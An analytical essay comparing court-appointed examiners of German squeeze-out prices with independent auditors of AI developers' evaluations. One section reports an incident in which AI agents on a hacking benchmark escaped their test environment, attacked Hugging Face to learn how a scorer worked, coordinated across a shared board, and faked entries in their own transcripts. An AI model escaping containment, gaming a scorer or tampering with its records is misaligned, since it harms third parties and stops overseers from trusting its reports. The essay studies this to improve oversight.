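Cryptography can also protect the run logs. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If the developer later deletes the third of five runs, the hash in the fourth entry no longer matches the entry before it, and an examiner who holds a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. But the log can't reveal a run that the developer never entered.

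Computing records can help an examiner find missing runs, but they are much better at exposing secret training than discarded test results. The examiner compares the work a developer declares with the capacity of its chips. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares work that used 6.9 million. The missing 300,000 chip-hours could hide a substantial training run. But repeating a 200-task test might take only a few hundred chip-hours, too few to notice in a total of that size.

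Brundage and colleagues also want cryptographic "proof of training", which would help an auditor check how a model was made. They include it in AAL-3, so examiners can't count on it in 2026.

### What the logs added after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were responsible.

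OpenAI's preliminary findings, published on 21 July, said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which outside investigators read the logs, found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, they had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check their transcripts, so they needed a way to make it look as if they had earned the flags.

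Developers could not have removed the agents' main motive for the attack by hiding the solutions more carefully. Agents that want to fool a scorer may also tamper with the records that human examiners rely on, and some of these agents did.

The logs also showed that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR attributed roughly 95% of the agents to the internal prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day, also names the internal model as the main driver.

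Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. The team could identify the agent behind only three of the 15 messages about the attack.

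OpenAI repeated this check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, the team traced 93 of 100 new random messages to the exact action that had produced them, and believed it had found who wrote six more. The team estimated that its transcripts now covered a little over 90% of the activity.

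Financial auditors pick delivery notes at random and look for the matching invoices. An AI examiner could likewise pick entries from a developer's server records and look for the matching test runs. This would be a good way to find runs the developer had left out, provided that the server records came from a separate system.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. On its last visit, the team discovered that agents had faked some entries in their own transcripts. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An examiner who receives run logs should therefore ask whether the tested model could have altered them.

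Three people could not read all this material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR warns that its analysis agents made mistakes, often took the side of the agents they were studying, and might have lied without anyone noticing. A model from another developer would have been more independent, but OpenAI would have had to share its confidential logs outside the company.

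The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so their figures may be too low for work that involves reading this many logs.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The team could not query the internal prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems directly. The team's remit also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did but must rely on OpenAI's own account of why its monitoring failed.

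A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised these terms as extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and thanked OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI supplied enough to correct its own first account of the motive, but it could have refused and left the investigators with a selection covering about 30% of the activity. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for longer, might at least notice such gaps sooner.

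### Why developers refuse access

Developers' strongest reason for limiting access is security. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, and each additional person with access gives thieves another possible route. Reading rooms and enclaves reduce this risk but don't remove it. The examiner can also request less access, since checking the 22% score requires the transcripts but not a copy of the weights.

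The Frontier Model Forum adds that detailed information about safeguards could help attackers bypass them. That justifies keeping the information out of a public report, but not withholding it from an examiner who has agreed to confidentiality. Privacy law may also restrict access to training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some material. Tools that test a dataset without revealing it can help with privacy, and an examiner may be able to comply with export controls by using staff who are permitted to see the material.

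The Forum also objects that full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and may depend on infrastructure that a company can't share securely. Examiners can avoid many of these problems by reproducing only a sample of the results, concentrating on results near a threshold, or running the tests on the developer's own systems. With the last option, the company doesn't have to share its infrastructure, but the examiner has to trust that infrastructure or find a way to check it.

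Developers also point to a shortage of suitable examiners. The Forum says few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. A company may reasonably refuse to give its most sensitive material to a group with poor security. But if companies refuse every outside group, none can gain the experience the work requires.

An AI examiner usually has only the access its contract gives it, whereas the examiner of a German squeeze-out has a legal right to information. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should assume that the missing evidence would have counted against the company. They cite ISA 705 in support, but under that standard auditors only limit or withhold their opinion, or resign, because missing evidence doesn't show that the accounts are wrong. Even so, a developer that withheld the transcripts should not describe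 its 22% figure as independently verified.

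## How the price in a squeeze-out is examined

In a German squeeze-out, the Stock Corporation Act determines who appoints the examiner, what the examiner may ask for and what its report must contain.

### The procedure in order

*Expulsion of minority stockholders*, an English translation of sections 327a to 327f of the Act, sets out most of the steps. Those sections also incorporate parts of sections 293c to 293e, which cover the examination of contracts between companies.

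1. A shareholder with at least 95% of the share capital demands that the general meeting transfer everyone else's shares to it for cash (section 327a).
2. That shareholder sets the price, and the company's management must give it the documents and information it needs (section 327b). It usually hires an accounting firm to value the company.
3. The majority shareholder writes a report justifying the price. On its application, a court selects and appoints one or more examiners to check whether the price is appropriate (section 327c).
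4. The examiner may demand information (section 293d) and reports in writing (section 293e).
5. A bank guarantees the payment before the company calls the meeting. From then on, shareholders can read the draft resolution, three years of accounts and both reports (sections 327b to 327d).
6. The meeting votes. Once the resolution is in the commercial register, the minority's shares belong to the majority shareholder (section 327e).

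The majority shareholder can pass the resolution with its own votes, so the minority depends on getting a fair price. Former shareholders can later ask a court to raise the price, but a low price is not grounds for overturning the resolution.

Under section 293e, the examiner's report must state which methods were used to set the price, why they were suitable, and any special difficulties that arose. If several methods were used, it must also give the price each would have produced and the weight each received. The report must end by declaring whether the price is appropriate. In the invented AI case, the rule about several methods would require an examiner to publish the score under every harness the developer had tried, not only the 22%.

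An "appropriate" price compensates shareholders for the full economic value of their shares. The Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) added in *Ertragswertmethode zur Bestimmung des Anteilswerts bei einem Squeeze-Out* (2025) that any valuation contains many forecasts and estimates, and that courts can review only whether these are defensible, not whether they are correct. Auditors apply a similar test when they ask whether an accounting estimate is reasonable.

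### What the income formula leaves open

German valuers mostly follow IDW S 1, a standard from the Institute of Public Auditors in Germany (IDW). It values a company by its future surpluses, on the basis of its existing business plans and from the point of view of its owners. It leaves out savings that only the squeeze-out itself would make possible. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

**value = earnings / (discount rate − growth)**

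Earnings are what the company will make next year, and growth is how fast they will rise each year after that. The discount rate is the return investors could expect from a comparable investment elsewhere. With earnings of €10 million, growth of 1% and a discount rate of 7%, the company is worth 10 / 0.06, or €166.7 million. With a discount rate of 6.5%, it is worth 10 / 0.055, or €181.8 million.

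Lowering the rate by half a percentage point therefore adds about €15 million, or 9%, and repeating the division would not show which rate was right. BayObLG makes a similar legal point, that choosing the income method does not determine how to estimate the earnings or which discount rate to use.

Valuers usually calculate the discount rate by adding a risk premium to a base rate taken from government bonds. The risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares in general (the market premium), multiplied by a "beta" that measures how strongly the company's shares move with the market. In the Bavarian case, which concerned a maker of clay roof tiles, the valuer used a base rate of 0.15% after tax, a market premium of 5.75%, a beta of 0.85 before the effect of debt, and long-term growth of 0.5%. Ignoring debt, the discount rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 5.75, or about 5.0%. If the beta were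 0.95, the rate would be about 5.6% and the same earnings would be worth 11% less.

The valuer took the beta from 16 comparable companies, so the choice of those companies can change the price substantially even if the arithmetic is correct.

### The Nexus examination

Nexus AG makes software for hospitals. In November 2024 Project Neptune Bidco, a company controlled by funds that the investment firm TA Associates advises, offered to buy Nexus's shares for €70 each. By the summer of 2025 Bidco held just over 95% of them. The remaining shareholders owned about 834,000 shares, worth €58 million at the offer price.

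The squeeze-out price was also €70.00. Bidco started from the volume-weighted average share price over the three months before it announced the squeeze-out on 28 April 2025. The German financial regulator BaFin put this average at €69.16, and Bidco rounded it up, which cost it about €0.7 million. Bidco had hired the accounting firm A&M to advise on the price and value the company. The regional court in Mannheim appointed a second accounting firm as examiner on 20 May, on Bidco's application.

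RSM Ebner Stolz's *Bericht über die Prüfung der Angemessenheit der Barabfindung*, the examiner's report of August 2025, lists the main documents it used:

- audited accounts for 2022 to 2024
- the business plan for 2025 to 2029
- the company's articles and its entry in the commercial register
- minutes of supervisory board meetings from 2023 to May 2025
- a market study by the research firm Gartner
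- two studies of the market and competitors by a consultancy that TA had hired
- A&M's valuation models and working papers
- public information, mainly from the capital markets

The examiner also lists six meetings. A&M attended all of them, Nexus two and Bidco one, and no minority shareholder attended any. The examiner met A&M alone on 16 June to discuss the share price and the business plan, and on 9 July to discuss the comparison companies and the beta. There were also many working-level discussions, particularly with A&M.

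Nexus's management board and Bidco's management each confirmed in writing that their information was complete. These confirmations are representations, like the answers on METR's checklist for Anthropic. The examiner also had A&M's electronic models, so it could test the calculations directly.

RSM Ebner Stolz stated that it had not examined Nexus's bookkeeping, annual accounts or management. It said it had checked the parts of Bidco's report that dealt with the price, but not whether the whole report was complete and correct or whether the squeeze-out made business sense. A similar list of what was not checked would be useful in an AI examiner's report, because readers could see at once, for example, that nobody had checked whether the tested model was the released one.

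### Why the share price counted

The examiner first had to decide whether Nexus's share price was a good enough measure of its value. It used a draft IDW standard from May 2025, IDW ES 17, which grades share prices green, yellow or red on six criteria. If all six are green, the examiner can rely on the share price without an income valuation. A yellow grade means an income valuation is necessary, and a red one means the examiner cannot rely on the share price alone.

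RSM Ebner Stolz graded five criteria green and one, liquidity, yellow. Average trading on the main electronic exchange had fallen to about €77,000 a day in the three months, and some German courts had doubted that a share with trading below about €115,000 a day was liquid enough. The gap between buying and selling prices was also wider than for any company in the MDAX, Germany's index of medium-sized companies.

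Some of the green grades were debatable. Under the draft standard, a company with one controlling shareholder gets a yellow grade for ownership, and Bidco held about 95%. The examiner chose green because Bidco had acquired almost all of its shares shortly before, in voluntary deals with unrelated sellers, and the price had stayed stable. The liquidity grade already required an income valuation, so a second yellow would not have changed the formal consequence. But it would have added to the remaining doubts, and the examiner also had to judge how serious those were.

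The share price was also less independent of the buyer than a market price normally is, so comparing the squeeze-out price with the market average partly compares Bidco's price with itself. Nexus shares closed at €48.55 before the takeover offer, then jumped to €68.40 and stayed close to €70 because investors knew what Bidco was paying. The last five analysts' reports, from November 2024, all gave a target of €70.00 for the same reason.

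There are still good reasons to accept the average. No single shareholder controlled Nexus before the offer, and the great majority of its owners chose to sell at €70. The Federal Court of Justice has also held that a price pushed up by takeover speculation can still be used, because the higher price leaves shareholders better off. The three-month average is the legal minimum anyway, except in exceptional cases such as a share that hardly trades.

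A&M's income valuation came out below the average, so it served only as a check. It could have raised the price only if defensible assumptions had produced a value above €70.00 a share. The gap between the income value and €70.00 is therefore what matters to a minority shareholder.

### What the examiner recalculated and what it judged plausible

Chapters 6 and 7 of the report cover the income valuation. The table adds the share price from an earlier chapter, because it determined the squeeze-out price.

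| Part of the valuation | What the examiner did | What remained a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month average share price | Calculated it from Bloomberg data and got €69.15 | Whether the market price reflected the company's value |
| Base rate | Reworked A&M's calculation and also got 3.00% before tax | Whether to follow IDW's rounding rule |
| Interest income and costs | Retraced them in its own model of Nexus's profits, balance sheet and cash flow | What Nexus would invest and pay out |
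| Business plan for 2025 to 2029 | Checked the arithmetic and compared the plan with past results, the market and similar companies | Whether Nexus could achieve it |
| Profit margin after 2035 | Compared it with Nexus's own target and with similar companies | Whether the margin would really fall |
| Comparison companies | Followed A&M's selection and its reasons | Whether those companies were similar enough |

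The German wording sometimes makes it hard to tell how far a check went. RSM Ebner Stolz often uses the verb *nachvollziehen*, which can mean reworking a calculation or just following someone's reasoning. It uses the word for both tax calculations and the choice of comparison companies. An AI examiner that writes that it "reviewed" a test leaves the same doubt, and should state whether it ran anything.

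The business plan shows how much depended on judgement. Nexus expected revenue to rise from €261.5 million in 2024 to €400.3 million in 2029. It expected operating profit before depreciation to double from €59.5 million to €119.4 million, mainly because staff costs would grow more slowly than revenue. This would raise the profit margin from 22.8% to 29.8%, above the 27.0% target Nexus had previously given investors.

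The examiner checked that the figures were consistent, then assessed whether they were plausible by considering how Nexus had made the plan, whether it fitted past results and whether management could explain the differences. It called the plan's last two years ambitious but accepted them. An overoptimistic plan raises the value of the company, so it does not harm the minority shareholders, who would be at greater risk from a plan that was too cautious.

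A&M's assumptions for the years after 2029 worked in the other direction. It assumed the margin would fall back to 27.0% by 2035, because Nexus's management expected more competition once the market calmed down. On the €501.6 million of revenue forecast for 2036, a margin of 27.0% gives €135.4 million, while 29.8% would give about €149.5 million. The difference of about €14 million would recur every year and grow with the company. The examiner found the lower margin appropriate because it matched Nexus's target and lay within the range for similar companies. This is reasonable, but another examiner could defend 28%, and redoing the calculations would not show who was right.

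The market evidence was also mixed. Much of the planned growth depended on SAP, a large German software company, withdrawing its hospital product. TA's consultants thought 80% to 90% of SAP's hospital customers might switch to another supplier by 2035. But in a 2023 survey by the consultancy Roland Berger, 57% of the hospitals using the SAP product did not plan to change their information system. The examiner reported both findings and treated the expected switching as a temporary boost.

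Some of the cross-checks were weaker than they may look:

- **Past budgets.** A&M compared Nexus's budgets for 2022 to 2024 with the actual results, which were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. The examiner went through this comparison. It suggests that Nexus did not habitually lean one way, but these were one-year budgets, so they say little about its ability to forecast 2029.
- **Comparison companies.** Most of Nexus's main competitors were not listed on a stock exchange or were up for sale. A&M therefore used eight others, three of them Japanese and none German. The examiner itself warned that their growth and margins could not simply be transferred to Nexus.
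- **Market multiples.** A&M also estimated the value from what investors paid for other companies relative to their profits. Its income valuation was above the range from listed companies and at the top of the range from company sales. This supports the view that the income value was not too low. But the Stuttgart appeal court, which the examiner cites, holds that such a comparison can confirm a full valuation and never refute it. A test that cannot count against a result is only weak support for it.

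Both firms arrived at a base rate of 3.00% after following the IDW recommendation to round to the nearest quarter of a percentage point. Their agreement confirms that they applied this convention correctly, but it doesn't test the convention itself. Rounding can change the rate by up to an eighth of a point, which in the example with earnings of €10 million moves the value from €166.7 million to about €163 million or €170 million.

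The same applies to the market risk premium. RSM Ebner Stolz acknowledges that nobody can determine it exactly, and German valuers generally rely on a range recommended by an IDW committee. BayObLG held that an examiner's membership of the IDW, or even of that committee, does not by itself suggest bias against minority shareholders. That seems fair, but two impartial firms that take their figures from the same recommendation will share any mistake in it, just as an AI developer and the examiner checking its evaluation may both use the same weak harness.

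Even a careful examiner can miss small errors. One chart in the Nexus report gives the German market for hospital information systems as €577 billion in 2024, although the report puts all IT spending by German hospitals at €9.8 billion. The chart's figure should presumably be in millions. The error is harmless, but outsiders can find errors like this only because the report is public.

### The opinion

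RSM Ebner Stolz concluded that its report was unqualified on every point and that it "confirms in full the appropriateness" of the price. The form of this conclusion is closer to reasonable assurance than to limited assurance. It covers the price as a whole, so a reader who saw only the conclusion would not know that the examiner had recalculated some parts and merely found others plausible.

The opinion also depended on events in the six weeks between the end of the examination and the general meeting on 25 September. RSM Ebner Stolz stated that the price would have to reflect any significant change during that time in Nexus's finances or in the basis of the valuation. In the roof-tile case, the valuer and the examiner both issued updates for the day of the meeting. Slightly higher interest rates and stricter emission targets had lowered the value, so the examiner confirmed that the price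 was still appropriate. An AI examiner could issue a similar update on the day of release.

### Working alongside the valuer

The examiner of the Nexus price began work on 2 June and finished on 13 August, the same date as A&M's valuation. It reports that it worked partly in parallel with A&M, examining interim as well as final results, but that it reached its opinion independently. In the roof-tile case, the valuer's report is dated 5 May 2021 and the examiner's 7 May. Two days is hardly enough to examine a company valuation from the beginning, so that examiner had probably seen drafts too.

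Critics of parallel examination argue that the examiner becomes too close to the valuer. An examiner that discussed the comparison companies with the valuer in July may find it awkward to reject them in August. It may also come to think of the valuation as partly its own work. It is probably more likely to anchor on the valuer's figure if it has watched the valuer develop it.

Courts and practitioners tend to emphasise that if the examiner finds a mistake in a draft, the valuer can fix it before the majority shareholder publishes the price. There is also little time to examine the valuation after it is finished, because Section 327b requires the price to reflect the company's circumstances on the day of the meeting. At Nexus, just under five months passed between the announcement and the meeting. According to RSM Ebner Stolz, German courts regard up to six months as normal for valuing the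 company, examining the price and preparing the meeting.

The timetable is a good reason for the two firms' work to overlap, but not for showing the public only the result. RSM Ebner Stolz wrote that, by the end, it and A&M no longer had any differences of opinion that affected its verdict. That leaves open whether they had disagreed earlier, and about what. A shareholder would want to know whether the examiner had raised no objections or had, for example, persuaded A&M to lower the discount rate by half a percentage point, which would be strong evidence that the examination worked.

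METR faced the same difficulty when Anthropic revised its sabotage report in response to METR's comments, and METR published a review of each version. A squeeze-out examiner could more simply list every change to the plan, the discount rate or the growth rate that resulted from its questions, with the effect of each on the price per share. The two firms could still work at the same time, and minority shareholders could see what the examiner had contributed.

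### How Austria's examination differs

In Austria a court also appoints the expert, but the procedure differs, according to Baker McKenzie's *Squeeze-out of Minority Shareholders after Completion of the Takeover* (2025). A shareholder needs only 90% of the shares to force a squeeze-out. That shareholder and the company's management write the report on the price together, and shareholders can read the reports at least a month before the meeting.

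Austrian law also gives more weight to a successful takeover offer. If at least 90% of those who received the offer accepted it, and the meeting votes on the squeeze-out within three months, the offer price counts as adequate. Nexus would have missed that deadline, because its offer closed in January 2025 and the meeting took place in September. Germany has a comparable rule, but only for a separate kind of squeeze-out under takeover law. The Nexus examiner therefore treated the high acceptance rate only as an indication that the offer price was adequate.

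The company's supervisory board must also examine the reports and give its findings in writing. This second check may add little independence if the majority shareholder has its own people on the board. At the German roof-tile company, for example, the chairman of the supervisory board was also the only managing director of the majority shareholder.

The most important difference is what the expert examines. Baker McKenzie states that the Austrian expert must check the accuracy of the report as well as the price, whereas the Nexus examiner excluded the general accuracy of Bidco's report from its work. Under the German approach, a price can pass even if the report contains mistakes unrelated to the price. For an AI developer, the German approach would resemble checking whether the 22% score supports release, and the Austrian approach would add a check of everything else in the developer's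 risk report.

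## What happens when a squeeze-out valuation is done again

A court-appointed examiner confirmed the Nexus price in full, but in Germany former shareholders can ask a court to review such a price in appraisal proceedings (*Spruchverfahren*). The judge reassesses the company's value as of the same date, so these cases provide some evidence of what a first examination misses.

### Who may apply and who pays

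Engert (2020) explains in *How (not) to administer a liability rule* that shareholders can apply for a court review of the price even if they did not oppose the deal. If they lose, they normally pay only their own expenses. The other side pays the court fees, any expert opinions and a lawyer for the shareholders who did not apply. If the court raises the price, every former shareholder receives the increase, with interest at five percentage points above a statutory base rate.

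Applicants therefore risk very little. According to LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court ruling, they should share the court costs only if their application was obviously inadmissible, for example because it was late or abusive.

### What the judge takes from the first examiner

Before a reform in 2003, courts often heard new experts and had the company valued again from scratch. The reform allowed judges to build on the first examiner's work instead. A judge can now question the examiner about its report. *Appraisal proceedings on the squeeze-out at VTG Aktiengesellschaft* (Arendts, 2022) reports that the Hamburg court planned to do this in the case of VTG, a railway wagon lessor. If the answers leave serious doubts, the judge can still appoint a new expert.

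Sometimes the first examiner also calculates the new price. In the squeeze-out at the film company Odeon, the majority shareholder had paid €1.57 a share. The Munich court asked the examiner to repeat the calculation with a beta of 0.85 before the effect of debt and a base rate of 0.3% before tax. The result was €1.72 (Arendts, 2023), and the court ordered the majority shareholder to pay that price (LG München I, 2023). Repeating the calculation is much cheaper than a new valuation, but it leaves unchanged any part of the examiner's model that the judge did not think to question.

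Courts disagree about how much they must decide for themselves. In OLG München's *Tatrichterlicher Überprüfungsmaßstab im Spruchverfahren* (2021), the appeal ruling on the broadcaster Sky Deutschland, the judges treated the two main parts of a valuation differently:

- **The business plan.** The court checks that the plan rests on correct information, is realistic and does not contradict itself. If it passes, the court must accept it, even if another plausible plan would give shareholders more.
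- **The valuation method and discount rate.** The majority shareholder's choices do not bind the court, which must make its own estimate and get as close as it can to the true value.

The court therefore reviews the method behind the plan and derives the rest independently. The appeal court in Zweibrücken had taken a narrower view in 2020, under which judges only check whether the valuation is defensible.

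Even when a court makes its own estimate, it is not allowed to settle every doubt in the shareholders' favour. The effects of doing so would compound, as they do when managers always pick the favourable end of a range, and the result would no longer reflect the true value.

Many courts also leave a price unchanged if their own figure is only slightly higher, usually by no more than 5%, a difference auditors would call immaterial. Arendts, a lawyer who writes about these cases, objects in *Cash compensation for the squeeze-out at HypoVereinsbank* (2022) that the constitution guarantees full compensation and therefore allows no such margin. In June 2024 the Munich court raised the price at the carmaker Audi from €1,551.53 to €1,754.71, as Arendts (2024) reports in *Appraisal proceedings on the squeeze-out at AUDI AG*. The increase was about 13.1%, which is too large for the margin to apply,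 according to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2024). Arendts noted that the parties could still appeal.

### Why the price can rise but not fall

A German court can't set the price below what the majority shareholder offered. This protects people who have lost their shares against their will. It also protects those who did not ask for a review, because the court's decision covers them too and one person's application could otherwise lower everyone's payment.

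Engert argues that this protection encourages low offers. Suppose a court's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between €80 and €120 a share. If the majority shareholder offers €100, which is fair on average, half the time the court will find a higher value and add an average of €10, so the majority shareholder should expect to pay €105. If it offers only €80, the court will add €20 on average, so it should expect to pay €100, which is €5 less than with the fair offer.

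This strategy is limited because the examiner still has to confirm the price, the share price usually sets a minimum, and interest makes a low offer more expensive. Engert also acknowledges that nobody has properly tested whether majority shareholders offer too little for this reason.

### What the studies found

For *Appraisal proceedings after Squeeze Out*, Weimann collected data on 477 squeeze-outs from 2002 to 2013. About 86% of those that took effect led to appraisal proceedings. Of the proceedings that had finished at first instance, about 75% ended with a higher price. By the end of 2013 the increases came to €609 million, or about 5% of the €11.22 billion that the minority's shares were worth, and many cases were still open. The data came from an investors' association that had taken part in many of the proceedings.

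Engert summarises three other studies, by Puszkajler and Sekera-Terplan (2015), Henselmann and colleagues (2013), and Croci, Ehrhardt and Nowak (2017). The first two cover appraisal proceedings in general, including those after mergers.

| Study | Sample | Share with an increase | Average increase | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimann | 477 squeeze-outs | About 75% of cases finished at first instance | – | – |
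| Puszkajler and Sekera-Terplan | 262 proceedings | Roughly 80% | 26.3% before the 2003 reform, 14.1% after | Just over 9 years before, 4 years after |
| Henselmann and colleagues | A separate sample, collected by hand | Roughly 80% | – | 6.6 years before, 2.9 years after |
| Croci, Ehrhardt and Nowak | 119 proceedings after squeeze-outs | – | 35.0% before, 19.7% after | About 4 years |

The smaller increases after 2003 could mean that first valuations got better. The reform made the court responsible for appointing every examiner, and Croci and colleagues found signs that the original offers rose. But the reform also allowed judges to rely on the first examiner, and a judge who does that will probably find fewer reasons to change the price. The averages can't separate the two explanations.

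The durations reported for cases after the reform are probably too short, because the studies could include only finished cases. None of the studies in the table could have counted the HypoVereinsbank case, in which the court took 14 years to rule. Shareholders voted on the squeeze-out in 2007, and applications reached the court in 2008. According to LG München I's *Grundsätze der angemessenen Barabfindung* (2022), the court rejected them in June 2022 and left the price at €38.26. Several applicants then appealed.

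### What an increase proves

It would be wrong to conclude from these figures that examiners make a serious mistake in three out of four cases.

Engert notes that many of the increases behind the 80% figure came from settlements, so courts must have ordered increases in a smaller share of cases. He doesn't give a separate figure. In a settlement, the majority shareholder may agree to pay more just to end an expensive case, and no judge then decides whether the examiner was wrong.

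Shareholders are also more likely to apply if they think they have a good case. This has a limited effect on the squeeze-out figures because most squeeze-outs go to court. If the 14% that went unchallenged in Weimann's study would all have ended without an increase had they been challenged, the share with an increase would fall from 75% to about 65%. Oxford Law Blogs' *Appraisal Litigation in Germany* similarly reports litigation in more than 80% of eligible cases among 161 deals that took companies off the stock exchange between 2005 and 2015.

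The court can raise the price but can't lower it, and this one-way risk matters more. If the original price is right on average and the judge's valuation is equally likely to come out above or below it, about half the cases would show an increase even though the examiner had made no mistake, and the other half would show no change. The 75% rate is higher, but low offers could explain the difference just as well as poor examinations could.

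Retests of AI models can mislead in the same way. If ten outside groups repeat a developer's test and only those that get a higher score than the developer publish, their results will make the developer's elicitation look weak even if all the differences are due to chance. An examiner who collects outside scores to judge a developer's record should also look for scores lower than the developer's.

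Finally, the court and the examiner may have used different assumptions. In a case described in LG Bremen (2018), applicants argued that even German government bonds carried some risk, so the 2.75% base rate taken from those bonds was too high. They also disputed the 5% market risk premium, saying nobody could prove it scientifically. A judge who agreed would raise the price without finding any error in the examiner's calculations.

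### Sky Deutschland

The majority shareholder of Sky Deutschland paid the minority €6.68 a share in 2015, the three-month average share price. Its valuer had calculated an income value of €6.30, which fell to €5.69 when interest rates rose before the shareholders' meeting. The court-appointed examiner approved the price, but 124 people applied to have it raised.

Over four hearings in 2017 and 2018, the Munich regional court questioned members of the examiner's staff, who also supplied five written additions to their report. The court then raised the price to €6.77 by lowering the market risk premium and no longer deducting tax on future gains in the shares' value that came only from inflation. Three years later the appeal court reversed both changes.

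| Valuation | Base rate before tax | Market risk premium | Tax on gains from inflation | Value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuer, June 2015 | 1.0% | 5.5% | Deducted | €6.30 |
| Valuer, on the day of the meeting | 1.5% | 5.5% | Deducted | €5.69 |
| Regional court, 2018 | 1.5% | 5.0% | Not deducted | €6.77 |
| Appeal court, 2021 | 1.5% | 5.5% | Deducted | €5.69 |

The two courts used the same business plan and the same model, yet the regional court's value was 19% higher. An expert hired by some minority shareholders had reached values of up to €9.89 with other assumptions. The appeal court thought some values in this range were better than others. It reasoned that the market risk premium after tax already reflected tax on gains from inflation, so the valuer had to deduct that tax from the earnings too. Hengeler Mueller (2021), the law firm that represented the majority shareholder,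 reports that the court also considered a premium of 5.5% a better estimate for mid-2015.

The first examiner could not settle the tax question. It had approved the deduction in its report, and the regional court relied on the examiner's later statements when removing it. But the examiner had told the court that it did not consider the other view wrong. Asking the original examiner again helps explain why it made a choice, but is less useful for deciding between two choices it finds acceptable.

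The appeal court's final estimate was €5.69, below the original price, but it could not reduce the price, so the shareholders kept the €6.68. A study that counted only first-instance decisions would still record Sky as a success for the shareholders.

The appeal exposed a weakness in the first examination, though it didn't change the price. The valuer's and the examiner's reports both left out revenue, programme costs and subscriber assumptions for the third year of the plan onwards. The majority shareholder wanted to keep them secret because they could have revealed what Sky expected to pay for football rights. The valuer and the examiner had seen the figures, and the regional court accepted the plan without asking for them.

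The appeal court ordered the company's majority shareholder to disclose the figures behind the plan. It held that an examiner's statement that a plan is plausible is not enough if nobody else can see the facts behind it. After seeing the figures, the judges found the plan very ambitious but plausible. Sky later missed nearly all of its targets, but this made no difference, because the court had to judge the plan by what people could have known in July 2015.

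When an AI examiner writes that redacted evidence supports a developer's conclusion, readers cannot check this for themselves, and the regional court left Sky's shareholders in the same position. The examiner may well be right, as the examiner at Sky was, but only someone else with access to the same evidence can find out. Not every court requires disclosure. In 2016 the Berlin regional court refused to give applicants the accountants' working papers in the Ventegis Capital squeeze-out and left the price at €2.70, according to IVA Valuation's *Squeeze-out bei der Ventegis Capital AG*.

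### Hypo Real Estate, VTG and Tarkett

Germany nationalised the bank Hypo Real Estate after the financial crisis and then squeezed out the remaining shareholders at €1.30 a share. The shareholders argued that this price undervalued the bank's future earnings, but in June 2013 the Munich regional court refused to raise it. A court-appointed expert had found no errors in the valuation, and the court would not consider any later recovery, according to MTR Legal's *Minority Shareholders Do Not Receive Increased Cash Compensation at Hypo Real Estate*.

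The courts treated both Sky's poor results and a recovery at Hypo Real Estate as irrelevant. That is fair when the question is what the shares were worth on one day, but it means appraisal proceedings rarely test whether a forecast came true, which is what someone relying on an AI safety forecast would most want to know.

The price at VTG was €88.11, according to SdK's *Squeeze-Outs börsennotierter dt. Aktiengesellschaften*, a list from an investors' association. The Hamburg court appointed the accounting firm BDO as examiner in April 2021 and has reportedly since raised the price by 16%, to €102.37. The appeal court reportedly heard the case in May 2026. If it reverses the decision, the outcome will be the same as at Sky.

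The flooring company Tarkett may be a clearer case of a mistake. The Frankenthal court reportedly raised the squeeze-out price to €21.12 because the original expert report's method was flawed. The majority shareholder has appealed, so this finding is not final either.

### When a share price can replace the valuation

Judges can avoid many of these disputes by using the share price. In 2023 the Federal Court of Justice approved this in a case about a domination agreement, which lets one company direct another. The companies had used an income valuation to set the terms, but the lower courts had judged those terms by the companies' share prices. Morgan Lewis' *German Federal Court of Justice Boosts Relevance of Stock Exchange Price* (2023) explains that a judge may choose a different method from the one behind the offer, and that the market doesn't have to be perfectly efficient. The court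 confirmed in 2024 that judges may use the share price.

The share price is unsuitable if the shares hardly trade, outside investors hold few of them, the price has moved without explanation or been manipulated, or the company has broken its disclosure duties. In other cases the judge may not need an income valuation, as OLG München's *Maßgeblichkeit des Börsenkurses für die Ermittlung der Barabfindung und der Ausgleichszahlung* (2021) held. The Munich regional court added in February 2026 that the two methods are independent, and that one has to be checked against the other only if its suitability is in doubt.

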